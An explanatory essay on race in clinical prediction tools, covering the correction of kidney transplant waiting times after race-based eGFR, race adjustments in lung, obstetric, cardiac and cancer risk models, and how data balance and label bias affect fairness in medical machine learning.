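The ban did not help people whose listing the old equation had already delayed, so OPTN's board voted unanimously to correct their waiting times, as UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* reports. From 5 January 2023, every kidney transplant programme had a year to notify its candidates and search for old test results. A Black candidate qualifies if a past result was above 20 with the race multiplier but 20 or below without it. UNOS then moves the start of the candidate's waiting time back to the date of that test.

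Dexter Welch, a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, began dialysis in April 2018 and joined the list in 2019, with his waiting time counted from the start of dialysis. In late 2023 the hospital found a test from September 2011 that put his estimated kidney function at 23 with the multiplier and 19 without it. UNOS added the 2,417 days between the test and dialysis to his waiting time, which gave him 6.62 more points. By then he had spent more than a year too ill to receive a kidney.

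The credit treats Welch as if he had joined the list on the day of the test. A White patient with an eGFR of 19 in 2011 who also joined the list in 2019 would get no credit for those years, because a low eGFR normally counts only after registration. Some candidates may therefore get back more time than the multiplier took from them. But nobody can know when Welch's doctors would have referred him if his report had shown 19, and a rule requiring proof would have helped hardly anyone.

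### Did the credits lead to transplants?

Khazanchi and colleagues evaluated the policy in March 2026, using records on 181,314 candidates, 31% of them Black. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). The median credit was 1.7 years, and the middle half of these candidates gained between 0.9 and 3.0 years. The Associated Press reported in Newsday that 7,484 of the candidates with credit received a kidney during the study.

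The researchers used an interrupted time series. They fitted one trend to the transplant rate before the policy started and another to the rate afterwards, then looked for a jump between them. Unlike a simple comparison of averages, this method accounts for a steady rise that was already under way. But it can't separate the policy's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time. A comparison group helps, because a general change, such as a sudden increase in donors, should affect other candidates too.

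The rate jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates (95% confidence interval, 3.5 to 7.0). Other candidates had no clear jump (95% confidence interval, −1.8 to 0.7). The study had only a year of data from before the policy, and the ban on race-based estimates took effect midway through that year, so some of the jump may be a delayed effect of the ban.

Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, had already reached a similar result by another method. They followed 166,099 candidates over 28 months and adjusted for differences such as age, diagnosis, insurance and time on dialysis. The rate of transplants from deceased donors rose for Black candidates but not for similar non-Black candidates. They found no apparent difference between the groups in deaths on the waiting list after the policy began.

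L. Ebony Boulware, a physician who wrote a commentary on the study by Khazanchi and colleagues, concluded that better care for Black candidates had not harmed anyone else. The evidence for this is weaker than her conclusion suggests, because waiting-time credit changes the order of the list without increasing the supply of kidneys. If the supply is fixed, then with the study's mix of candidates, a gain of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings for Black candidates would mean a loss of about 2.4 per 1,000 for everyone else.

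The study's interval for other candidates rules out a fall that large, but it compares them with their own earlier trend. If supply grows, they can keep their earlier rate and still get fewer kidneys than they would have without the policy. Supply did grow in Li's data, where total kidney transplants, including those from living donors, rose from 49,296 to 54,621. White patients received 845 more than before, although their share fell from 42.6% to 40.0%. Most of that fall matched a drop in their share of new listings. Black patients received about 980 more transplants than they would have if their share had stayed the same. Those figures cover both policies and can't show who would otherwise have received the kidneys.

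After the initial jump, the rate for Black candidates fell by 0.10 transplants per 1,000 listings each month, which would cancel the gain in about four and a half years. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund attributes the decline to the policy being a one-time correction of a past wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rate fell just as fast among other candidates. Garimella also points out that many patients never reach the waiting list, for financial and social reasons that a new equation can't fix.

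### Who missed the correction

By July 2023, halfway through the year they had been given, only 12 of 232 transplant programmes had confirmed that they had finished, according to OPTN's *6 Month Waiting Time Modification 1 Year Race Neutral eGFR Monitoring Report*.

In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) examined what happened at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois. UNOS had identified 274 Black candidates there for possible credit.

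| Result | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Received credit | 109 (39.8%) |
| No suitable laboratory record | 104 (38.0%) |
| Already had a transplant | 26 (9.5%) |
| No longer on the list | 26 (9.5%) |
| Had died | 9 (3.3%) |

Those who received credit gained 298 years in total, with a median of 1.7 years. About half of the 213 candidates still waiting when the hospital reviewed them received credit.

It is unclear how many of the other 104 had lost time. The old multiplier may never have affected some of them, while others may have had a qualifying test at a clinic whose records Northwestern didn't have access to. The rule treats both groups the same way. It also favours patients who had regular blood tests years before their kidneys failed. A patient who first learned of his kidney disease when he needed emergency dialysis has no old result to submit, although he may have had the worst care.

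National figures point to the same problem. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) describes a study by Jesse Schold, which found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received credit in the first year, with wide variation between centres. Schold suggests that some centres were better at finding records, or that some patients had better access to care and so had more tests to find.

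OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) tightened the rules from September 2025. Programmes must now write down which sources they will search and tell every candidate whether they found anything. They must also have a procedure for confirming each candidate's race, because only people registered as Black or African American can receive credit (Poff, 2025, in a briefing of the same name). Commenters on the proposal worried that this could exclude candidates of mixed heritage. Even if a laboratory applied the multiplier to such a candidate years ago, the candidate can't regain the lost waiting time if the transplant list records another race.

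### Legal challenges

*Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility* (Robinson, 2024) reports that by October 2024 patients had filed at least ten lawsuits over the old equation, two of them class actions. Welch sued UNOS and Vanderbilt. In 2025 the court denied an injunction because Welch had already received the credit and was no longer active on the list. It rejected the claim against UNOS under Title VI, the federal law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, but let the same claim against Vanderbilt proceed. In February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia allowed a Black veteran's Title VI suit against UNOS to go ahead, according to Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*.

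The credits could also face a challenge from the opposite direction. In a 2026 rule, the federal agency that runs Medicare wrote that allocation and transplant decisions "should not be made on the basis of race" (quoted in The Federalist's *Trump Admin Ends Biden's Organ Transplant by Race Policy*, 2026). OPTN can defend the credits as correcting a past error, but programmes must still check a candidate's race before applying for one. The credit policy was still in force at the end of June 2026.

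## Should other clinical tools use race when it improves prediction?

The kidney equation was one of many clinical tools that adjusted for race. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) listed 13 of them. These are some of the others.

| Tool | What it estimates | How race changes the result |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure score | Risk of death in hospital | Adds 3 points if the patient is not Black |
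| STONE score | Chance of a kidney stone | Adds 3 of a possible 13 points if the patient is not Black |
| UTICalc | Chance of a urinary infection in a small child | About 2.5 times higher if the child is not Black |
| FRAX (US version) | Ten-year risk of a fracture | Multiplies a woman's risk by 0.43 if she is Black, 0.50 if Asian and 0.53 if Hispanic |
| Heart surgery calculator | Risk of death in a low-risk bypass operation | 0.586% for a Black patient, 0.492% for a White one |

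Vyas and colleagues object to race adjustments that raise Black patients' risk scores as well as those that lower them, because a low score can lead to a patient not getting a scan and a high one can lead doctors to advise against surgery. Developers usually added race because it correlated with the outcome, often without knowing why. Vyas and colleagues think genetics is rarely the reason, because people vary more within racial groups than between them. They think the effects of racism, such as chronic stress, are a more likely explanation. If they are right, a tool that adjusts for race treats the effects of injustice as a fixed fact about the patient, and it makes the injustice worse if the patient receives less care as a result.

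Some of the adjustments also had little evidence behind them. When other researchers tested the STONE score on new patients, race did not predict kidney stones.

Vyas and colleagues want developers to ask, before adjusting for race, whether the evidence is robust, whether there is a plausible causal mechanism, and whether the adjustment would relieve health inequities or worsen them. They still want researchers to record race, because otherwise nobody could see the inequities.

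The question about mechanism is the most disputed. Ladin and colleagues argue that an unexplained risk matters as much to a patient's decision as an explained one. If poverty and pollution have raised a woman's risk of diabetes, she has more reason to get tested, whether or not her doctor knows the cause.

Researchers have proposed four policies: remove race, keep it where it improves decisions, use it to compensate for poor records, or replace it with the cause it stands for.

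### Who gets the wrong treatment when race is left out

Suppose 2,000 patients fall into two types by age, blood pressure and other measured factors. Each type includes 200 people from group E and 800 from group F. Within each type, people in group E have twice the risk of people in group F, for a reason nobody has measured. Doctors treat patients whose risk is 10% or more.

| | Type 1, E | Type 1, F | Type 2, E | Type 2, F |
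|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 | 200 | 800 |
| True risk | 12% | 6% | 18% | 9% |
| Risk score without race | 7.2% | 7.2% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Treated without race | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Treated with race | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Leaving race out harms people in both groups because the score becomes an average that lies closer to the majority's risk. The 200 type 1 patients in group E miss a treatment they should have, and 24 of them will have the outcome. The 800 type 2 patients in group F get a treatment they are better off without, and 728 of them would not have had the outcome anyway.

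A fairness auditor could easily miss that using race produces the better policy, because that policy looks far less equal. When the tool omits race, doctors treat half of each group, sensitivity is 60% in both, and the false positive rates are 48% and 49%. When the tool includes race, doctors treat everyone in group E and nobody in group F.

It also looks like crude stereotyping, the objection Vyas and colleagues raise. Suppose researchers then find the cause, a pollutant that multiplies risk by five. Half of group E and an eighth of group F have been exposed to it. Doctors can now limit treatment to the exposed patients.

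| Extra input | Treated, E | Treated, F | Net benefit, E | Net benefit, F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 17.8 | −8.9 |
| Race | 400 | 0 | 22.2 | 0 |
| Exposure to the pollutant | 200 | 200 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Using race more than doubles the total net benefit, and using the cause triples it again.

The case for keeping race is that a doctor can always ignore correct information, so having it can't make her best decisions worse on average. Ladin and colleagues cite the economist Charles Manski and his co-authors for this argument, and add that it fails if the recorded outcome has label bias. The argument also depends on developers having enough data to estimate each group's risk correctly.

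### Lung function: race in the definition of normal

In a lung function test, a patient blows hard into a spirometer, which measures how much air comes out in total and in the first second. Doctors compare the result with the value they would expect for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. They usually call the result abnormal if it falls in the lowest 5% for healthy people.

American spirometers also lowered the expected value by 10% to 15% for Black patients and 4% to 6% for Asian patients, according to *Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis* (2025). The same result could therefore be normal for a Black child and abnormal for a White one. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* found that 36.9% of Black Americans exhaled an abnormally low volume of air in the first second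 by the White standard, but only 9.3% by the Black standard.

In 2022 the Global Lung Function Initiative published race-free equations that roughly average values across racial groups, and the American Thoracic Society recommended them the next year.

| | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| People with low lung volumes but no sign of obstruction | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
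| People with moderate or severe chronic obstructive lung disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Workers whose lungs would disqualify them from firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Yearly disability payments to veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

The firefighting figures include many people who would never apply for the job. Even so, the same result may increase a Black patient's disability pay but also lose him a job, or lead a surgeon to decide that his lungs are too weak for an operation to remove a cancer.

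These large changes barely affected how well the results identified people who had symptoms, went to hospital, developed lung disease or died. For every outcome, the AUROCs with and without race were within about 0.01 of each other. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) likewise cites evidence that race adjustment doesn't improve predictions of clinical events or complications after surgery. The usual argument for keeping race is therefore weak here.

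There is still no agreement on which lungs count as normal. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* suggests that childhood pollution, poor nutrition and unequal healthcare are more plausible reasons for the racial gap than innate differences. If these have damaged the lungs of people who feel well, a race-based standard hides the damage by counting it as normal. But if part of the gap is harmless, the race-free standard labels some healthy Black people as ill. The predictions can't settle this, because moving a cut-off changes who counts as ill without changing how the test ranks patients.

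Some hospitals have begun removing race from their calculations. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, and the University of California, San Francisco, did so recently. In a 2025 article, Khazanchi and three co-authors call for a review of compensation for workers whose lung damage the old equations may have understated.

### Vaginal birth after a caesarean

The original calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean subtracted 0.671 from the logarithm of the odds of success if the woman was Black and 0.680 if she was Hispanic. If a White woman had an estimated 70% chance of success, a Black woman with the same age, weight and medical history had a 54% chance. Vyas and colleagues ask what a doctor should do for a woman from the Dominican Republic who is both Black and Hispanic. The guidelines didn't cover her case, and applying both corrections would lower her estimate to 38%.

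The developers included race in the calculator but left out marital status and type of insurance, which also correlated with success in the underlying study.

The developers have since published a race-free version. Its overall accuracy is similar, but Coots and colleagues point out that the developers did not report accuracy for each racial group. An overall figure can hide large errors in a small group, so it doesn't show whether Black and Hispanic women now get better or worse advice.

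If the old difference was real, the new calculator probably overestimates Black women's chance of success, and some will choose labour because of that estimate and have avoidable complications. But doctors also decide when to stop a labour and operate. If they stopped sooner for Black women, the recorded success rate would partly reflect those decisions, and a calculator that reproduced it could discourage doctors from offering Black women labour at all. Checking calibration by group would reveal the overestimate but not the effect of doctors' decisions on the recorded rate, which is a form of label bias.

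### Heart risk and statins

Heart risk equations have differed in whether they use race. The early Framingham score did not use it, but predicted only coronary heart disease and so missed heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. Its best-known American successor, the pooled cohort equations, included race. PREVENT, the current set, leaves race out and predicts heart failure. It can use an index of social deprivation in the patient's zip code. Its developers report that it is suitably calibrated for Black patients.

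Coots and colleagues cite a projection that PREVENT would make about 17 million fewer American adults eligible for statins or blood pressure drugs, with Black adults losing eligibility more often than White adults. This drop doesn't measure the harm from removing race, because PREVENT also used newer data. The old equations had overestimated risk in every racial group, so many of the 17 million may not have needed the drugs. Most of them probably had a risk near the threshold, where treatment brings little gain.

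The projection also predates the 2026 guideline, which paired PREVENT with lower statin thresholds and made more adults eligible, not fewer. A race-free equation can therefore result in more or less treatment, depending on the threshold.

### Colorectal cancer recurrence

After surgeons remove a colorectal tumour, a risk score can help doctors decide who needs the closest monitoring for its return. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) used the records of 4,230 patients in Southern California to test whether such a score should include race. The cancer had returned within three years in 13.8% of Black, 13.0% of Hispanic, 12.5% of Asian or Pacific Islander and 9.5% of White patients.

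These are the results at a 5% threshold. Net benefit appears as a percentage of the highest possible value.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrences missed, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False positive rate, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False positive rate, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
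| Net benefit, without race | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Net benefit, with race | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |

Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race can make a model less accurate for minority patients and lead to worse care. Their calibration results support this. Without race, the model overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones, and adding race corrected most of this error. In all three minority groups, the model also missed a smaller share of recurrences when it included race.

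But including race widened the gap in false positive rates from 5.6 to 17.8 points and lowered net benefit for both Black and White patients. Among 1,000 Black patients, the model with race would find about two more recurrences and raise about 85 more false alarms. At a 5% threshold, finding one recurrence is worth 19 false alarms, so the harm from the extra alarms outweighs the benefit of finding the extra recurrences.

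The numbers are too small to settle the question. The study included only 554 Black patients, and the difference in missed recurrences among them was about one person. For Hispanic patients, close follow-up for everyone would have had a net benefit of 67.5%, higher than any of the models.

Khor and colleagues also fitted a separate model for each group, which uses race as fully as possible. These models had lower net benefit in all four groups than the model that left race out. The true risks were known in the example of groups E and F, but here the developers had to estimate them from a few hundred patients per minority group, and the errors in those estimates outweighed any benefit from using race.

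### How much better do decisions get?

Even with plenty of data, better calibration may improve decisions very little. Coots and colleagues built two simple models of diabetes risk from a survey of about 18,000 Americans. Both used age and body mass index, and one also used race. Guidelines recommend a blood test at a risk of 1.5% or more. The model without race clearly underestimated risk for Asian people and overestimated it for White people.

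Coots and colleagues then estimated how much good each model would do, weighing the benefit of finding diabetes against the cost of testing. The model with race did only 0.2% better. Both models led to the same decision for 94% of people, and most of the others had a risk close to 1.5%, where a test does about as much good as harm. The gain was much larger for groups E and F because the decision changed for half of those patients.

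The estimate depends on a deliberately simple measure of benefit. Still, it shows that calibration alone can't justify using race. Coots and colleagues say that developers must weigh the benefit against harms that nobody has yet measured, such as stigma and support for the false idea that races are biologically distinct.

### Race as a correction for poor records

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, give a different reason to include race. A risk factor predicts less well in a group whose records are less reliable, and a model that includes the patient's race can adjust for this.

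Their example is family history of colorectal cancer. They studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants had more colorectal cancer, but fewer reported a family history of it (5.9%, versus 8.4% of White participants), and more said they didn't know. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer within ten years by about 80% for White participants and by only 2% for Black participants. A model that left out race estimated a 26% increase for everyone, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants.

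Adding race to the model increased the Black share of the higher-risk half of participants from 66.1% to 74.4%. Ranking hardly improved; the AUROC for Black participants rose from 0.608 to 0.611. The main effect would be to recommend screening for more Black patients, whose risk the model without race had underestimated.

Missing family histories probably explain only a small part of this result. Suppose that 10% of the Black participants who reported no family history really had one, which is four times the gap in reporting between the two groups. If family history had the same true effect in both groups, a reported history would still raise a Black participant's odds by about 67%, not the estimated 2%. The unreported histories would also raise the average risk among Black participants who reported none by about 8%, but their estimated odds were 38% higher than those of similar White participants.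 Other kinds of misreporting or other causes of cancer must also play a part, as Zink and colleagues acknowledge. The pattern remained when they adjusted for education, income and insurance.

Using race can also add error when the outcome being predicted is unreliable. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026) compared models trained with and without race on emergency department records. It warns that including race may make a model underestimate the chance of admission for some groups. Admission is a doctor's decision, so a model can learn from race which patients doctors admitted in the past instead of which patients were sick enough to need a bed. The study suggests that developers use race to check such models for unfairness, not to make predictions.

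### Replacing race with its cause

Everyone in this debate would prefer to measure the cause directly, as the pollutant example suggests. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) recommends tools that account for social and environmental factors instead of using race as a stand-in for biology. PREVENT's deprivation index is a step in this direction. So is estimating kidney function from cystatin C, which avoids the marker that differs by race. Vyas and colleagues describe a proposal to do the same with genetics. An index for grading donated kidneys gives lower grades to those from Black donors, and some researchers want it to use the donor's variant of the APOL1 gene instead of race.

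But the cause is often unknown or unrecorded. Education, income and insurance did not account for the racial difference that Zink and colleagues found. Zip code measures are also group averages, so a wealthy patient in a poor neighbourhood gets the same value as his neighbours. Better records would help, and Ladin and colleagues note that the agency that runs Medicare is pressing hospitals to ask patients about food, housing, transport, utility bills and personal safety. Until developers have such data, removing race is a different policy from replacing it, and only replacing it can be expected to produce the gains in the example.

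### The GUIDE recommendations

Ladin and colleagues wrote GUIDE to help developers decide whether to use race. Their panel of 14 experts met five times between November 2020 and November 2021, and each of GUIDE's 31 statements needed support from at least 75% of those voting. The panel generally opposes using race in prediction, but would allow it where leaving it out would harm people of colour. It gives different advice for shared decisions and for rationing.

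In a shared decision, such as whether to have a prostate biopsy, accuracy takes priority. A developer may include race only if its effect is statistically robust, independent of other facts that doctors could collect, and large enough to change some patients' decisions. Race fails this test in lung function models because it adds almost nothing to the predictions. The colorectal evidence isn't robust enough, and the developers of the new caesarean calculator haven't published the figures needed to apply the test. Race could meet the criteria in diabetes screening, where it changes the advice for 6% of people, but the panel accepts that a race-free model may often be preferable when the clinical benefit is so modest.

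When a resource is scarce, GUIDE makes reducing disparities the main reason to include race or leave it out. Diabetes illustrates why scarcity needs a different rule from individual decisions. Including race barely matters to most people deciding about a blood test, but it can redistribute a fifth of the places on a lifestyle programme. Ladin and colleagues describe models built on more than a million Americans with prediabetes, among whom Black patients had about a 35% higher risk of diabetes than White patients. If a health system offered the programme to the quarter of patients at highest risk, Black patients would get 31% of the places under a model without race and 51% under a model with it.

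The rationing rule favours using race in the diabetes programme, where it raises Black patients' priority, but would count against using it in the heart failure score, where it lowers their priority for specialist care, even if the prediction were equally accurate. Coots and colleagues object to judging the heart failure score this way, because patients who are not Black may actually be at higher risk and gain more from the care. They also warn against using the score in hospitals that serve poorer patients. The Black patients in its original data may have been unusually healthy, because people who already had a cardiologist were more likely to reach the cardiology ward.

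GUIDE also recommends that developers explain why they used race and report performance for each group, and that doctors tell patients when a prediction depends on race. The panel did not set a numerical threshold for how much race must improve prediction to outweigh the objections to using it, and expects the answer to vary from one clinical decision to another.

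## Does representative data make outcomes fair?

The colorectal cancer study and CKD-EPI's validation both included few Black patients. When a model works badly for a group, collecting more data from that group fixes some causes of the unequal performance but not others.

### Where a model's error comes from

Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, divide a model's average squared error within a group into three parts:

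error = squared bias + variance + irreducible error

Suppose a developer trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample of patients. Bias is the distance between the models' average prediction for a patient and the best possible prediction. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one sample to the next. Irreducible error is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction, because the inputs don't fully determine the outcome. For a woman whose true risk is 10%, a prediction of 10% is still off by 90 percentage points if she falls ill and by 10 if she doesn't.

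A group's share of the training data can affect bias and variance but not irreducible error. This table applies the framework to six causes of unequal performance.

| Cause | Example | Would more of the same data help? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | An X-ray model trained mostly on men | Yes | A simpler model |
| A model too simple for both groups | One age effect for men and women whose risk rises at different ages | No, a new mix only moves the error | A more flexible model |
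| Same inputs, different outcome | Creatinine in Black and non-Black patients | Only if the model can tell the groups apart | Another input, or separate models |
| Noisier measurement | Abdominal ultrasound in patients with obesity | Little | A better test |
| Mislabelled outcomes | Healthcare spending as a stand-in for illness | No | A different target |
| A harder task | Older patients with several illnesses at once | Little | Measuring the missing factor |

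Mislabelled outcomes cause different problems depending on whether the errors are random. If a tenth of a group's diagnoses are wrong at random, a model that is right 90% of the time will appear right only 82% of the time. More data can help the model find the right pattern despite the noise. If the errors all go one way, as when doctors regularly miss a disease in women, the model learns the mistake and looks accurate on test data that contains the same mistake.

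### Balancing men and women in chest X-rays

The best-known evidence for balanced data comes from Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained models to detect 14 chest diseases and varied the share of women in the training images from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. They kept the number of images and the number of cases of each disease constant. They repeated the experiment 20 times and checked the result with three types of neural network and a second dataset.

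Models trained only on images of one sex did worse on the other. Even when the minority sex made up 25% of the training data, average performance for that sex was significantly lower than with balanced data. But models trained on half-female data did about as well on women as models trained only on women, and much better on men. In this case, balancing the data made performance more equal with little loss of accuracy.

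Balanced data did not close every gap, however. Petersen and colleagues point out that, for some diseases, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the models did worse on women even when trained only on women. One suggested explanation was that breast tissue casts a shadow over the lower lungs, which would make the task harder.

A month later, two of the same researchers helped test that explanation in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023). The study used the same two collections of X-rays but only one image per patient, because some patients had more than 100. In one collection, pneumothorax models did better on men regardless of the share of women in the training data, but in the other they did better on women. Anatomy can't easily explain a gap that changes direction between datasets. Cropping out the lower two-fifths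 of every image, which removed the breasts, didn't close the gap.

They also trained pneumothorax models on each collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only when the test images came from the first collection, regardless of where the training images came from. The cause probably lies in how that collection was assembled or labelled. Weng and colleagues found signs of widespread labelling errors there. Software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and such software can misclassify "no change from previous" as a healthy result when the patient is still ill. If labelling errors caused the gaps, adding more women to the training data would not address the cause.

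Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a general rule for when a group benefits from a larger share of the training data. They took models already trained on a mixed set of images or text and trained them further on 11 datasets of equal size, in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether they made up all of the new data or none of it. But a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the new data included none from that source. Neither a group's rarity in the original data nor the model's initial performance on it reliably predicted whether the group would benefit from a larger share.

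How differently the model represented the two groups internally was a better predictor. If it represents sick men and sick women similarly, and healthy men and healthy women similarly, what it learns from one sex carries over to the other. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race made little difference, while balancing it by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised accuracy by two or three percentage points.

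These results don't refute the 2020 study. The models had already seen both groups before the experiment, and the effects were larger when Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch. The researchers also warn that institutions could use the finding as an excuse not to collect data on marginalized groups.

When real medical images are scarce, developers can try to generate synthetic ones. *FairGen* (2026) added such images to the training data, and in one comparison the AUROC for men, the worse-served group, rose from 0.71 to 0.74. The gap between men and women narrowed mostly because of this improvement, rather than through levelling down. But a dataset represents only a particular population, so a gap that closes in one hospital may reopen in another. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) found that the models that best combined fairness and performance on one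 dataset were often no longer the best on data from elsewhere.

### Changing the mix in the kidney data

Kidney equations are one case in which balancing the data by race does not help. Black participants made up 31.5% of the data behind the 2021 creatinine equation. CKD-EPI reweighted those data to vary the Black share from 0% to 100%, and refitted the race-free equation each time. This changed the error in each group but not the difference between the groups.

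Refitting can only move both groups' estimates in the same direction, as the two race-free versions in the earlier section showed. Even an all-Black dataset would give roughly the 2009 equation with the multiplier applied to everyone. Its estimates would be about 4 points too high for Black participants and more than 11 points too high for others, so the gap in error between the groups would still be between 7 and 8 points.

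In this example, the gap between groups would remain even if the dataset included every adult in America. Choosing the mix of patients means deciding which groups get the larger errors, and it can't make the equation better for everyone. Cystatin C narrowed the gap because it was a better measurement.

Extra inputs don't always narrow the gap between groups, though. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Improving the Performance and Racial Fairness of Algorithms*, estimated GFR from electronic health records. Adding inputs such as patients' other illnesses and using a more complex model significantly reduced the error, but the error remained higher for African American patients and the gap did not shrink. They conclude that developers need to find more objective patient characteristics.

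### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The most influential study of label bias in medicine is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nurses and appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year.

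The researchers obtained one such algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those who scored above the 55th to their doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted patients' healthcare costs, as it was built to do. Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile of these scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. On average, Black patients therefore had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

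Black patients at the hospital had, on average, 58% more active illnesses than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). They had fewer outpatient visits and almost twice as many emergency visits. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explains that even when total spending was equal, more of the spending on Black patients went to care such as emergency visits for diabetes complications. People who have trouble getting care have lower medical costs than their illnesses would suggest, so an algorithm that predicts cost rates them as healthier than they are.

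The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors' judgement had done little to correct the scores, since Black patients made up only 18.2% of those actually enrolled.

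The researchers then trained new models on the same kind of data with different targets. One predicted cost, and another predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 26.7% under the illness model. The increase was smaller than in the simulation, which used patients' actual illnesses instead of predictions. The researchers also worked with the algorithm's manufacturer to test a target that combined cost and health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

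More data could not have achieved this. A model trained on a larger sample would have predicted cost more precisely, and an audit that compared predicted with actual cost would have found little wrong. The new target is also imperfect, because the programme should go to the patients it would help most, and counting illnesses identifies them only if they are also the sickest. The count also misses undiagnosed illnesses, which are more likely in a group with poor access to care.

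### When the measurement is wrong or missing

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen from the red and infrared light that passes through a finger. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the devices tend to read too high in people with dark skin. A model that uses these readings may be trained on a representative sample with correctly recorded outcomes, but one of its inputs is still wrong for one group.

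Suppose a ward gives oxygen to patients whose oxygen saturation reads below 92%, and the pulse oximeter reads two points too high for patients with dark skin. A patient whose true level is 90.5% reads 92.5% and gets no oxygen. A model that takes the reading as an input inherits the error, and a model trained to predict the reading can't detect it. If a developer also has a record of skin tone and arterial blood tests, which measure oxygen directly, a model can learn to subtract the two points. It can't remove errors that vary unpredictably from patient to patient, and reducing those requires a better device.

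Other inputs are missing altogether, and more often for some groups. In *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) studied 36,296 intensive care patients and found that doctors ordered fewer laboratory tests for women, Black patients and people with public insurance. Medical need may explain some of this, but a model that uses each patient's latest results would still have older information about these patients.

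Developers usually fill in missing results with estimates. In a simulation where a minority group made up about 1% of the population, two standard ways of doing this gave almost the same AUROC for the whole population, but the minority's AUROC differed by 0.1. The method that was better for the minority when results were missing because of poor access was worse when they were missing because of a testing guideline designed for the majority. So developers have to know why results are missing, and they can't learn that from the dataset alone.

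### Why a perfect model still shows gaps

Even if a developer solves all these problems and has unlimited, representative data, the best possible model will still generally perform unequally across groups whose health differs, as Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*.

Groups C and D, from the earlier section on treatment thresholds, are an example. Every score was correct, yet sensitivity was 80% in group C and 50% in group D. Mean squared error was higher in group C, at 0.086 against 0.064, because more of its patients had risks of 10% or 20%, where the outcome is harder to predict. Which group the model seems to treat unfairly therefore depends on the measure, as one would expect from the impossibility theorems.

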